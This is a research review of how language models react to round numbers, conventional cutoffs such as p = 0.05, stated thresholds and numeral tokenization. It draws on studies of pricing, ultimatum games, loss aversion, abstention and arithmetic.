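Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for random numbers in seven languages, 75,600 times in all. One of them, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In about 10% of cases it proposed something "central", usually 50 or 67 for the range up to 100, and immediately rejected it. In about 60% it eventually just picked a number, often citing well-known choices such as 42 or 73. The rejection of 50 is what we would expect if the model followed a convention against obvious answers. But the number it chose in its reasoning often differed from the one it printed, so the reasoning is weak evidence of what determined the answer.

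A single fixed preference for or against round numbers can't produce both patterns in one model. Different models could each have a different fixed preference, and the existing studies don't rule this out, because the investment advice came from commercial GPT models while Ansari tested small open-weight ones. The tasks also differ, since portfolio percentages have to add up to 100.

A better test would keep the model and the scale fixed and change only the request. One prompt could ask for a random percentage, and another for an estimate of the percentage of households that own a dog. If the model prefers round numbers in estimates but avoids them in random answers, 40% should be more likely than 39% and 41% in the estimates and less likely than both in the random answers. Also running the test on base models would show whether they round their estimates before instruction tuning.

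The answer also matters for correcting grades. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures a grading model's preference for particular numbers by asking it for random ones, then uses the result to adjust its scores. The adjustment relies on the model having similar preferences in both tasks. Suppose a model gives 10% of essays a 70 and 1% a 71, but when asked for a random number, it has a 0.1% chance of picking 70 and a 2% chance of picking 71. Dividing the grading shares by the random ones would raise the ratio of 70s to 71s from 10 to 200, making the rounding worse. The numbers and the division are illustrative. In one version of the method, the grading instructions come before the request for a random number, which might make the preferences in the two tasks more similar.

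### Round amounts in the prompt

The earliest evidence that models respond differently to round amounts they read comes from a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues. They asked which of two stocks, A and B, a model would invest in if one of them made a loss i% of the time, and varied i from 0 to 100. GPT-4o mini's probability of choosing A had clear peaks where i was a multiple of 10. For instance, the probability would be higher at a loss rate of 30% than at 29% or 31%.

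These peaks are hard to interpret because the paper describes the prompt inconsistently. According to the text, GPT-4o mini was given a prompt about losses on stock A, so its probability of choosing A should fall as i rises. But according to the graph's caption, the losses were on stock B. If the text is right, round loss rates made the model more likely to choose the losing stock, and if the caption is right, they made it less likely to. The study therefore shows that round loss rates affected the model's choices, but not whether they made it more or less cautious.

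GPT-4o's curve had no such peaks, but according to the text, Shaikh and colleagues gave it a different version of the prompt, so the two models' curves aren't comparable. GPT-4o also preferred A at every loss rate above zero. If that preference was strong, a change in its log-odds at round amounts would barely affect the probabilities. Shaikh and colleagues say the peaks also appeared with other wordings, but they don't show those results, and no one seems to have repeated the test on newer models.

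A peak of this kind changes the response only at the round amount, while the left-digit effect, a jump in response where the leading digit changes, also affects the amounts above it. In the illustrative table, the log-odds of buying a product fall by 0.1 with every extra dollar. One column adds 0.5 at $40 only, to show a peak, and another subtracts 0.5 at $40 and above, to show the left-digit effect.

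| Price | Smooth curve | Peak at $40 | Left-digit effect at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| $39 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| $40 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| $41 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| $42 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.45 |

An experimenter who compares only $39 with $40 can detect a change at $40, but must also test $41 to tell whether it is a peak or a lasting change. A peak can also reverse the answer twice. If the smooth log-odds of buying were already slightly negative at $40, the peak would make the model buy at $40 but refuse at $39 and $41.

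Models can also react strongly to a difference of one when neither number is a multiple of 10. Lovering and colleagues told GPT-4o that somebody had drawn a marble from 98 blue and 99 red ones, and let it complete the sentence with the colour. The correct probability of red is 50.2%, but GPT-4o assigned it 99.7%. Experimenters therefore need to compare a flip between 99 and 100 with the step from 98 to 99 before treating it as evidence of a round-number effect.

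In the same experiments, base models' probabilities were further from the correct ones when one number in the prompt was much more common in ordinary text than the other. This suggests that a number's familiarity can influence a choice. But Lovering and colleagues measured only the sizes of the frequency gap and the error, so the correlation doesn't show that models favour the more familiar number. Small numbers are also generally more common than large ones, so numbers that differ in frequency often differ in size too. In the tuned GPT models, a larger frequency gap mostly went with a smaller error.

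### Whole-dollar prices

The left-digit effect has much better support in people. Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *More than a Penny's Worth*, analysed sales of 3,500 products at 25 American retail chains. When a price ending in 99 cents rose by one cent, shoppers responded as if it had risen by more than 20 cents. Patel (2026), in *Left-Digit Bias*, found in a field experiment at the ride company Lyft that about half of the total decline in demand occurred at whole-dollar boundaries.

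Strulov-Shlain's explanation is that shoppers give extra weight to the dollar digit. For example, if shoppers act on a perceived price that gives 80% weight to the exact price and 20% to the number of whole dollars, they perceive $4.99 as about $4.79 and $5.00 as $5.00, so the extra cent feels like 21 cents. Patel notes that experiments on whether people misperceive such prices have given mixed results.

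No published study seems to have tested this effect directly in a language model's choices. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) notes that little research has examined how place-value boundaries affect models, although the time people take to compare two-digit numbers changes abruptly from one group of ten to the next.

The closest work on shopping varies the price level but doesn't isolate the effect of the price's ending. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models. When two products had matching ratings, in some cases the models chose the cheaper one almost every time, and Llama 4 Maverick's bias towards it was 93.2 percentage points. A model with this bias may prefer $19.99 to $20.00 simply because it is cheaper. To find a left-digit effect, the experimenter has to check whether raising the price from $19.99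 to $20.00 changes choices more than raising it from $19.98 to $19.99.

Models also may not make the same errors with digits as people do. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), models had to choose whether 791 or 685 was closer to a required concentration of 785 parts per million. Some chose 685, which shares two digits with 785 but is much further away. A shopper who paid too much attention to the first digit would make the opposite choice, 791. With five-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B made errors of this kind in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.41%. At 1,000, the number of tokens may change along with the leading digit, so that amount is a poor place to test for a left-digit effect alone.

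### Why round limits make demand drop

Patel shows that demand can fall abruptly at whole-dollar prices even if nobody misperceives them. In this model, each shopper has a true value V, the most the product is worth to them, and a threshold T, which is always a whole number of dollars or infinite. They consider the product only at prices below T, and buy it only if the price is also below V. Their cutoff is therefore the smaller of the two, and demand at a price p is the share of shoppers whose cutoff is higher than p:

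Q(p) = P(min(T, V) > p).

Patel assumes that the true values are spread out, with no group of shoppers sharing exactly the same V. Demand can then jump only at a whole-dollar price n, and the size of the drop is

Q(just below n) − Q(n) = P(T = n and V > n).

Suppose 60 out of 100 shoppers buy at $4.99, and 20 of the 100 have a threshold of $5. Thirteen of these 20 value the product at more than $5, and the other seven value it at $4 to $4.50. At $5.00, demand falls by only 13, from 60 to 47, because the other seven had already stopped buying at a lower price.

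The drop shows how many shoppers have a cutoff of exactly $5, but not how much they value the product, which could be worth $5.50 or $9 to them. On Patel's reading, then, a value inferred from a reversal at a round price may be only a lower limit on what the product is worth to the chooser.

Patel tests the model on data from an earlier experiment in which 4,223 Americans stated the highest price they would pay for each of 20 household products. They had a reason to answer honestly, because they bought a product if a randomly chosen price fell below their stated limit. Without sales tax, about 13% of the limits were whole-dollar amounts. Patel treats each of these as a real threshold, but some people may have rounded their answer.

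Adding a sales tax gives more information about these limits. Suppose somebody has a $5 threshold and the tax is 8%. If the product is worth $6 to them, they can pay up to $5.56 before tax, so their stated limit is still $5. If it is worth $5.20, their limit falls to $4.81. Patel estimates that 41.5% of the whole-dollar limits changed under the local sales tax and 52.2% under a tax three times as high. The theory predicts an increase, but this one isn't statistically significant.

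A person who rounds to the nearest dollar might also say $5 in both cases, so an unchanged limit doesn't prove that they have a threshold. Limits that change are more informative, because under Patel's theory an 8% tax can only move a $5 limit to between $4.63 and $5, whereas someone who always rounds to whole dollars would have to move to $4 or lower.

### When a model's stated limit predicts its choices

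Separate runs of a language model can stand in for separate shoppers. Suppose a model reasons about a fee before answering, and in 40% of runs it writes that it will pay up to $50. If it always follows its written limit, acceptance must fall by 40 percentage points once the fee passes $50. The drop at any amount equals the share of runs with that limit. If 65% of a model's written limits were multiples of 5, about the same share as among the percentages in the GPT-5.4 portfolios after a web search, then 65% of the total fall in acceptance would happen at multiples of 5. But models may round spending limits more or less often than portfolio percentages.

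The wording of the limit determines where the drop occurs. Patel's shoppers buy only below their threshold, so they stop buying at $5.00. A model that writes "up to $50" should accept $50.00 and refuse $50.01, while a left-digit effect would appear between $49.99 and $50.00. Testing all three prices can distinguish the two. The test doesn't work for a refund, because a model that writes "at least $50" also switches between $49.99 and $50.00.

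Greedy decoding would hide the spread of limits because it produces only one piece of reasoning for each fee. If that reasoning always contains a limit of $50, acceptance falls from 100% to 0% at $50, even if the model would write that limit in only 40% of runs at a positive temperature.

A model that answers with a single word doesn't first write a limit that could determine its answer. With random sampling, the probability of accepting changes smoothly with the log-odds, so acceptance jumps at exactly $50 only if the log-odds jump there. Asking the same model for its limit in a separate prompt doesn't settle whether its choices jump at round numbers, because the habit of writing round numbers may affect the stated limit without affecting the choice.

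Even a model that writes out its reasoning may answer against it, as Qwen3-4B did when it chose between $47 today and a larger sum later. The experimenter therefore has to collect many stated limits and separately offer the fee at amounts just below, at and just above each common limit. If 40% of the stated limits are exactly $50 but acceptance declines smoothly as the fee passes $50, the model rounds when it names a limit and doesn't use that limit when it chooses.

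## Thresholds taken from convention, from memory or from the prompt

A choice can also switch at an amount that isn't round. If a prompt gives a budget of $437, a model may accept every fee up to $437 and refuse $438, although people rarely write either number. Salient thresholds like this one matter because of what they mean in the situation. They can also come from convention, such as 18 years for adulthood, a p-value of 0.05 or an equal split. Others come from memory, such as the memory of a famous experiment.

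Many amounts are both round and salient. When two people divide 100 points, 50 is a round number and also the equal split, so a model whose choice flips at 50 could be responding to either. Changing the total to 74 separates the two causes, because the equal split becomes 37, which isn't round. A model that follows an equal-split rule would then switch at 37, while one affected by round numbers would still switch at a multiple of 5 or 10, such as 40.

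### The 0.05 convention

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) describes how this convention encourages researchers to treat a result below the threshold as showing an effect and one above it as showing no effect, and to ignore other evidence, such as the size of the effect.

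Results with p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 give almost the same evidence. In a standard two-sided test, the first estimate lies 1.969 standard errors from zero and the second 1.951. Yet McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude make the same error as researchers by treating evidence as either-or, both at 0.05 and at 0.10, another common cutoff. Adding principles from a statement that the American Statistical Association wrote to correct this error in people didn't help and arguably made the models worse. Larger and more recent versions weren't reliably better either, though the study, from April 2025, predates today's models.

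Both cutoffs are also fairly round numbers. Testing 0.20, which is round but rarely used as a cutoff, would help show whether the convention is responsible.

Whether the flip is an error depends on the question. If the question is whether a result is significant at the 5% level, the answer should change between p-values of 0.049 and 0.051, but if it is whether the patients who took a drug lived longer on average than those who didn't, the p-value is irrelevant. Similarly, a model advising a shop on whether a customer can sign a contract should change its answer at 18 if the law sets that age, but its estimate of the customer's maturity shouldn't jump at that age.

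### Which offers to reject

In the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, so a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. But human responders often reject low offers, and the conventional boundary is about 30% of the sum.

A model that also rejects offers below 30% may be responding to their unfairness, or it may be reproducing descriptions of the experiment from its training data. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tried to separate these explanations by changing what the responder gets for rejecting an offer. Twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, responded to offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37,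 40, 45 and 50 points out of 100, with 20 games per offer. A responder that rejected an offer got nothing in the standard version and 40 points in the altered version.

The fixed list of offers matters because the human boundary and the altered payoffs imply different answers only for offers between 30 and 40. In the original design, each model responded to offers made by the same model, and seven of the nine models in that test never faced an offer in this range.

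The table gives the thresholds of five models. A threshold here appears to be the highest offer that a model usually rejects.

| Responder | Threshold when rejection pays 0 | Threshold when rejection pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes its own points | none | 37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 30 |

According to Bin Tareaf, only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, put its threshold where the altered payoffs require. It was the only model with reasoning training, and it rejected offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen2.5-7B's threshold may also fit the altered payoffs. Bin Tareaf describes it as moving only part of the way, but a threshold of 40 loses the model no points, because accepting and rejecting an offer of 40 give it the same payoff.

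Some models showed little or no sensitivity to the offers. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when it could have had 40. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 rejected almost every offer in the standard version, where accepting always earns more than rejecting.

An average rejection rate would hide these differences. In the altered version, a model that rejected every offer would choose correctly for the six offers below 40 and lose nothing at 40. It would score at least 67%, better than the median model's 61%, even though its choices would not depend on the amount offered.

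### Does a threshold that moves show a preference?

Bin Tareaf argues that a threshold is evidence of a preference over outcomes only if it moves when the incentive changes, and that a threshold that stays at the human value whatever a rejection pays is a memorized boundary. Changing the incentive can expose models that repeat a human result regardless of the payoffs, but neither passing nor failing this test is conclusive.

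Qwen3-32B is Bin Tareaf's clearest case of a memorized boundary, because in the altered version it rejected 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points respectively. But a memorized boundary should have appeared first in the standard version, which the human results come from, and Qwen3-32B had no threshold there.

A slight concern for the other player would explain both sets of answers. Suppose the responder values each of the proposer's points at a fraction w of its own, and the proposer gets nothing after a rejection. In the altered version, the responder accepts an offer x if

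x + w(100 − x) > 40.

With w = 0.12 (an illustrative value), the left side is 38.4 for an offer of 30 and 41.0 for an offer of 33. The responder therefore rejects 30 and accepts 33, and in the standard version it accepts every offer, as Qwen3-32B does. On this reading, accepting 33 was worth the 7 points the model gave up, because it also gave the proposer 67.

Another of Bin Tareaf's experiments makes memory a more plausible explanation for Qwen3-32B's behavior. People who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly tend to defect more in the final round, when nobody can retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better, even in the final round. The model never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it were still playing the usual game.

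Testing a third rejection payment would help distinguish memory from concern for the proposer. If rejection paid 60 points, a responder with w = 0.12 would switch at about 54.5, while one relying on a remembered threshold would still switch near 30.

A model can also pass the test without having a preference over outcomes. R1-Distill's answers fit a rule of rejecting any offer smaller than the rejection payment named in the prompt. The rule doesn't depend on what the points are worth, yet its threshold follows the incentive perfectly as long as both numbers are in the same unit.

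An experimenter could detect this rule by making each accepted point worth two. A responder who cares about the outcome should then switch from rejecting to accepting at 20, but one following the rule would still reject every offer below 40. As another control, the experimenter could pay the 40 points to the proposer after a rejection. The number 40 would stay in the prompt, but the responder would no longer have a reason to reject low offers.

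### What most people would do

Models sometimes explain a switch by appealing directly to human behaviour. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models a list of eight choices. In the first row, both options paid 20 cents, one in a week and the other in four weeks. The earlier payment fell by a cent per row, to 13 cents in the eighth, while the later one stayed the same. The models had to reply with only the number of the first row where they would choose to wait, and the researchers then asked them why.

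A DeepSeek model switched at row 7, where the earlier payment was 14 cents, and wrote that this reflected "typical discounting behavior". When the researchers asked how it knew, it replied that it had no personal preferences, no inherent sense of time and no use for money. Grok switched at row 2. It first wrote that waiting three more weeks for one cent wouldn't seem worth it "to most people", then used a rough discount rate to justify waiting anyway.

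The row that DeepSeek called typical implies extreme impatience. By switching at row 7, the model takes 15 cents early but waits when the early payment is 14 cents, so a three-week delay reduces the value of money by 25% to 30%. At that rate, a dollar delayed by a year would lose more than 99% of its value. People can be very impatient about tiny sums, so this doesn't prove that the model misremembered human behaviour. But we can't infer much from the row number about how the model would treat larger sums or longer delays.

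The explanations are weak evidence of what caused the switch, because the models wrote them after giving the answer. A reply of 7 could also reflect a tendency to write 7, a popular choice when people or models have to pick a number. If the list began at 23 cents instead of 20, a switch caused by a remembered amount of 14 cents would move from row 7 to row 10, while a switch caused by a preference for the number 7 would stay at row 7.

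Instructions can also change the row at which models switch. Mazyaki and colleagues told the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, shifted their answers strongly in the expected direction. The others shifted far less, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to focus on the future. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, which is consistent with either a memorized row or a default answer unrelated to human behaviour.

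### A report that moves the switch point

A model can take a human threshold from the prompt instead of from memory. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this with loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. The parameter λ measures that weight. Someone with a λ of 2 counts losses double, so they accept an even chance of winning $6 or losing some amount only if the loss is less than $3.

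Each lottery in the experiment offered a 50% chance of winning $6 and a 50% chance of losing a whole number of dollars, from $2 upwards. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B first read the abstract of one of three research reviews, which estimated people's average λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. Each model completed 100 separate sessions per condition.

Yechiam and Tarabeih calculate a model's λ from the losses on either side of its switch. A model that accepts a loss of $3 and rejects a loss of $4 gets

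λ = (6/3 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.75.

Without an abstract, GPT-4o's average λ was 1.09, which corresponds to a switch between $5 and $6. After the abstract with the estimate of 1.96, it rose to 1.785, which corresponds roughly to a switch between $3 and $4. A person with a λ of 1.96 would also switch there, since 6/1.96 is $3.06. The list of amounts didn't include 1.96, so the model can't have found its switch point just by matching numerals. After the abstract with the lowest estimate, GPT-4o's λ was 1.043. Qwen's λ varied much less, from 1.047 after that abstract to 1.170 after the one with the highest estimate.

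These results are partly due to the models following instructions, because the prompt told them to answer using only the text provided. A person given that instruction and a report of strong loss aversion might also reject the riskier lotteries. The control prompt had no such restriction, so comparing the three abstracts with each other is fairer than comparing them with the control.

Yechiam and Tarabeih ran another experiment without this instruction. Both models read about a fictitious study with either 10,583 or 43 participants. In one version, half the participants accepted a loss of $3 and 55% rejected a loss of $4. In the other, most accepted losses of up to $6 and rejected a loss of $7.

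Qwen's average λ was 1.742 after the first version, almost the same as the 1.75 for a switch between $3 and $4. After the second version it was 0.940 for the large study and 0.929 for the small one, compared with 0.929 for a switch between $6 and $7. Qwen therefore copied the point where the majority of participants switched, and a study of 43 people influenced it as much as one of more than 10,000. GPT-4o's λ moved in the same direction, but by less.

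Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. The experiments support this for papers included in the prompt, but they don't show that papers in the training data have the same effect. GPT-4o was presumably trained on a lot of text about loss aversion, and the estimate of 1.96 comes from a review of 150 studies. Yet the model's λ was only 1.09 when the prompt contained no abstract.

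### Stated thresholds that models barely follow

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found that small open models barely changed their decisions to answer or abstain when the stated threshold changed. The study used short factual questions and a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for abstaining. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so it should answer only if p is greater than t.

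In Moon's tests of 12 versions of models with three to eight billion parameters, the form of the reply affected abstention far more than the threshold t did. A higher threshold should never reduce abstention, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points. When the prompt also told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the same increase in t lowered the rate by 0.8 points. At t = 0.75, adding that instruction raised the rate from 20% to 91%.

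A model's abstention rate can stay flat across thresholds even if the model uses them. If it estimates a less than 50% chance of being right on nearly every question, it should abstain on nearly all of them at thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.9. With the added line, OLMo 3's final version abstained on nearly all of the 500 questions, and when forced to answer those it declined, it was right only about a third of the time.

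To remove this explanation, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be correct. If the stated probability was 70%, a model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. Moon measured how much the probability of answering fell from the lower threshold to the higher one in cases where the rule requires a change, then subtracted the fall in cases where it doesn't. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1. A model that responded gradually, with the log-odds of answering rising one for one with the log-odds of being correct, would score 0.22. The average score was 0.037.

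The models did better when the prompt contained the same numbers but no question or answer. Their average score rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 models reached 0.30 to 0.51. So some of them can compare a probability with a threshold but fail to do so when judging their own answer. In the first test, two of the models also gave their own confidence in the answer about as much weight as the probability in the prompt, which would lower their scores.

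Better results on these comparisons don't necessarily carry over to real decisions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 even with its own answer in the prompt, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made it abstain only 3.4 percentage points more often. Larger commercial models respond more to the threshold, according to earlier work that Moon cites. Four of them abstained more as it rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than if they had always abstained.

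Training can make a model respond to a threshold without teaching it the rule. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5, 4% at 0.6 and only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more than at 0.5. Another version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding a request for a short reply made it answer 93% at a threshold of 0.75.

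### When an abrupt flip is correct

In the ultimatum game, the benefit of rejecting an offer shrinks gradually as the offer approaches 40, so a mistake at 37 loses only 3 points. A deadline can make the payoff jump. Rios-Sialer and colleagues, for example, had 30 models choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, such as $100,000, in ten years. The $100,000 arrives too late to count if the deadline is even one day short of ten years, but at exactly ten years it is worth $80,000 more than the smaller sum. A sensible chooser should therefore switch abruptly at ten years rather than gradually.

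The table gives the share of prompts in which two of these models chose the larger sum.

| Deadline | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | 99% | 95% |
| 50 years | 97% | 82% |

The other Claude models have the same step, from at most 3% below ten years to about 99% at ten. Although these answers are correct, Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute them to a heuristic, "under 10 years = short-term", rather than to reasoning about when the money arrives. Their main evidence is that the choices of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 begin to depend on the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years. Both sums arrive in time at those deadlines, so a model that understood the deadline should take the larger one.

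This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the proposed heuristic doesn't explain the failures either, because a model that chose the smaller sum only below ten years would still choose the larger one at 20 and 50. Second, Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't fail at those deadlines. Its curve is closer to the ideal than that of GPT-5.4, which the researchers describe as aware of the deadline. They support this description by pointing out that, with no deadline, GPT-5.4's share of long-term choices rose from 62.5% when the later sum was $100,000 to 100% when it was $300,000. But Opus's share also rose, from 81.2% to 100%.

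The experiment can't distinguish between the rules because the payout dates never changed and the researchers tested no deadline between five and ten years. A third rule, choosing the payout date closest to the deadline, also fits the step. The midpoint between six months and ten years is 5.25 years, so this rule would favour the smaller sum at five years and the larger one at ten. Two more prompts would distinguish the three rules.

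| Rule | Deadline 7 years, payout in 10 | Deadline 10 years, payout in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the larger sum if it arrives in time | smaller sum | smaller sum |
| Take the smaller sum below ten years | smaller sum | larger sum |
| Take the payout closest to the deadline | larger sum | larger sum |

The second prompt is a moved-incentive test because it keeps the deadline at ten years but moves the date at which the larger sum becomes worthwhile. If a model takes the smaller sum in this prompt and switches only when the deadline reaches twelve years, it is at least comparing the deadline with the payout date. Giving the deadline as 144 months and the payout as twelve years would then show whether the model compares lengths of time or just numerals.

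## How numerals are split into tokens

Many models use one more token for $1000 than for $999, and the two amounts have no token in common. The log-odds could jump between them for that reason alone. Since 1000 is also a round number, a flip there has at least two possible explanations.

### Digits, chunks and commas

Developers usually build a tokenizer, the routine that splits text into tokens, with a procedure called byte pair encoding. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Without further rules, only some numerals get their own token. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that GPT-3's vocabulary contained nearly all three-digit multiples of 10 but lacked many other three-digit numbers. In such a model, 710 might be one token and 711 two, so it is hard to separate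 the effect of roundness from the effect of tokenization at almost every multiple of 10.

Many developers have since imposed a rule for splitting numerals. One rule gives every digit its own token. Another gives a token to every string of one, two or three digits and cuts longer numerals into chunks of three from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Commas change these cuts because no token combines digits with a comma, so the digits of 8,302,080 form the chunks 8, 302 and 080, the same chunks as grouping from the right.

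| Numeral | One token per digit | Chunks of up to three digits |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 9 · 9 · 9 (3 tokens) | 999 (1 token) |
| 1000 | 1 · 0 · 0 · 0 (4 tokens) | 100 · 0 (2 tokens) |
| 1,000 | 1 · , · 0 · 0 · 0 (5 tokens) | 1 · , · 000 (3 tokens) |

When a tokenizer splits numerals into chunks of up to three digits, every whole number up to 999 is one token, and the count rises to two at 1000. When each digit is its own token, the count rises at 10, 100 and 1000. Under both rules, the token count of a whole number written without commas changes only at powers of ten, which are all round numbers.

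The first token can also change at round numbers. When numerals are split from the left into three-digit chunks, every number from 1000 to 1009 begins with the token 100, which is also the token for the number 100. The first token becomes 101 at 1010, 102 at 1020, and keeps changing at every multiple of 10 up to 9990. When amounts are written with commas, all those from 1,000 to 1,999 begin with the token 1.

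Tokenization can also affect the numbers a model writes. Suppose a model states the most it would pay, and its probabilities are 40% for $900, 25% for $1000, 20% for $1200 and 15% for $1500. Under greedy decoding, a model that writes one digit at a time starts with 1, because 60% of the probability is on numbers that begin with 1, and ends up writing 1000. A model with the same probabilities that writes chunks of up to three digits, starting from the left, writes 900 instead, because the token 900 has 40% and the token 100 has only 25%.

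### Which models use which rule

Current models use both rules. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and the early Llama models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open-weight models have a token for every number of one to three digits. *Benford's Curse* adds Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 to the single-digit group. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) checked the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and found that Phi-4 uses chunks. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 mainly uses chunks too.

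*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) inferred Claude's rule for splitting numerals from the token counts that Anthropic's interface returned in September 2026. The counts fit groups of three digits, but they can't show where a numeral is split, since 1000 would be two tokens as either 100 · 0 or 1 · 000. In 2023, Claude 2.1 still used byte pair encoding without a special rule for numerals. The rule can change within a model family, so experimenters need to check the tokenizer of the exact model they test.

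### How commas changed arithmetic

Addition provides the clearest evidence that these cuts affect a model's answers. Singh and Strouse asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add numbers of seven to nine digits, showing them eight worked examples before each problem. Writing the numbers with commas raised the accuracy of the March 2023 versions from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

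Commas might also help because people usually write long numbers that way, or because the extra tokens give the model more computation steps. Singh and Strouse tested both explanations on GPT-3.5. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places. Separators that grouped the digits in threes from the left, as in 830#208#0, added just as many tokens but didn't help and often lowered accuracy.

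The errors suggest why it matters where a numeral is cut. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, cutting from the left gives 830 · 208 · 0 and 352 · 945 · 6 for the addends but 118 · 315 · 36 for the sum. These chunks don't line up, because the first chunk of each addend is in units of ten thousand and the first chunk of the sum is in units of a hundred thousand. Commas line them up, so the thousands chunk of the sum is 302 + 529 = 831.

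When the sum was longer than both addends, as it is here, GPT-3.5's accuracy without commas was 8.25%. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which begins the second chunk, was wrong. When the sum was as long as one of the addends, accuracy was similar with and without commas. Random errors would not produce this pattern, so the model was probably following a systematic procedure that failed when the chunks were misaligned.

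These models are long out of date. Among their immediate successors, the effect was much weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 recovered most of the lost accuracy if it first repeated the problem with commas in the numbers. A model that reasons before choosing could likewise rewrite an amount and so change its tokens, which makes an effect of the original split harder to detect.

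Later research also suggests that chunks make arithmetic harder. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments in which splitting numerals into single digits consistently gave better results. In *IGC*, Dietz and Klakow (2025) built a calculator module into Llama 3.1 and found that chunks made it harder to infer the position of each digit. Aligning the module's digits from the left, as the tokenizer does, solved the problem. The survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls numeral tokenization a "persistent bottleneck", but the studies it cites for this date from 2023 and 2024.

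### Digits inside the model

A model that receives 375 as one token gets only a label, which doesn't contain the digits 3, 7 and 5. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models recover the digits anyway. They examined Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for each number up to 999, and Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit. For each digit position, they fitted a probe that maps the model's internal vector to a point on a circle. A digit t lies at

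(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)),

so 9 and 0 are neighbours. On numbers that Levy and Geva had held back from the fitting, the probes recovered every digit in about 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral. Most probes for other number bases stayed below about 20%, and probes that treated the whole number as a single digit succeeded less than 1% of the time.

To test whether Llama uses this code, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and had the model complete "375 + 0 =". Across all numbers up to 999, the model wrote exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. About half of the results were close to the intended number. The digit code therefore affects the output, but Levy and Geva don't claim it is the model's only representation of a number.

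If a model represents each digit of a number as a point on its own circle, its choices could jump at round numbers. The step from 198 to 199 moves one digit a tenth of the way around its circle, while the step from 199 to 200 moves all three digits by that much. If the three circles are the same size and at right angles, the second step is √3, or about 1.7, times as long. But 200 would then be as far from 201 as from 300, so the model would have to give the hundreds digit more weight than the units digit before it could judge a price.

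Llama 3 8B picked the larger of two numbers in 92% of cases when they differed only in the hundreds digit, and in 94% when they differed only in the units digit.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied how a model learns the individual digits of a number it receives as a single token. They trained small models on ordinary text with Llama 3's tokenizer, then tried to predict each number's last digit from the vector that the model looks up for that number's token. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the prediction scored 85.4. The score fell to 28.8 when they trained a model on text whose numbers they had swapped with those of other passages. The models thus learn much about a number's digits from the words around it. A model could therefore treat 990 as round without receiving its final 0 as a separate token.

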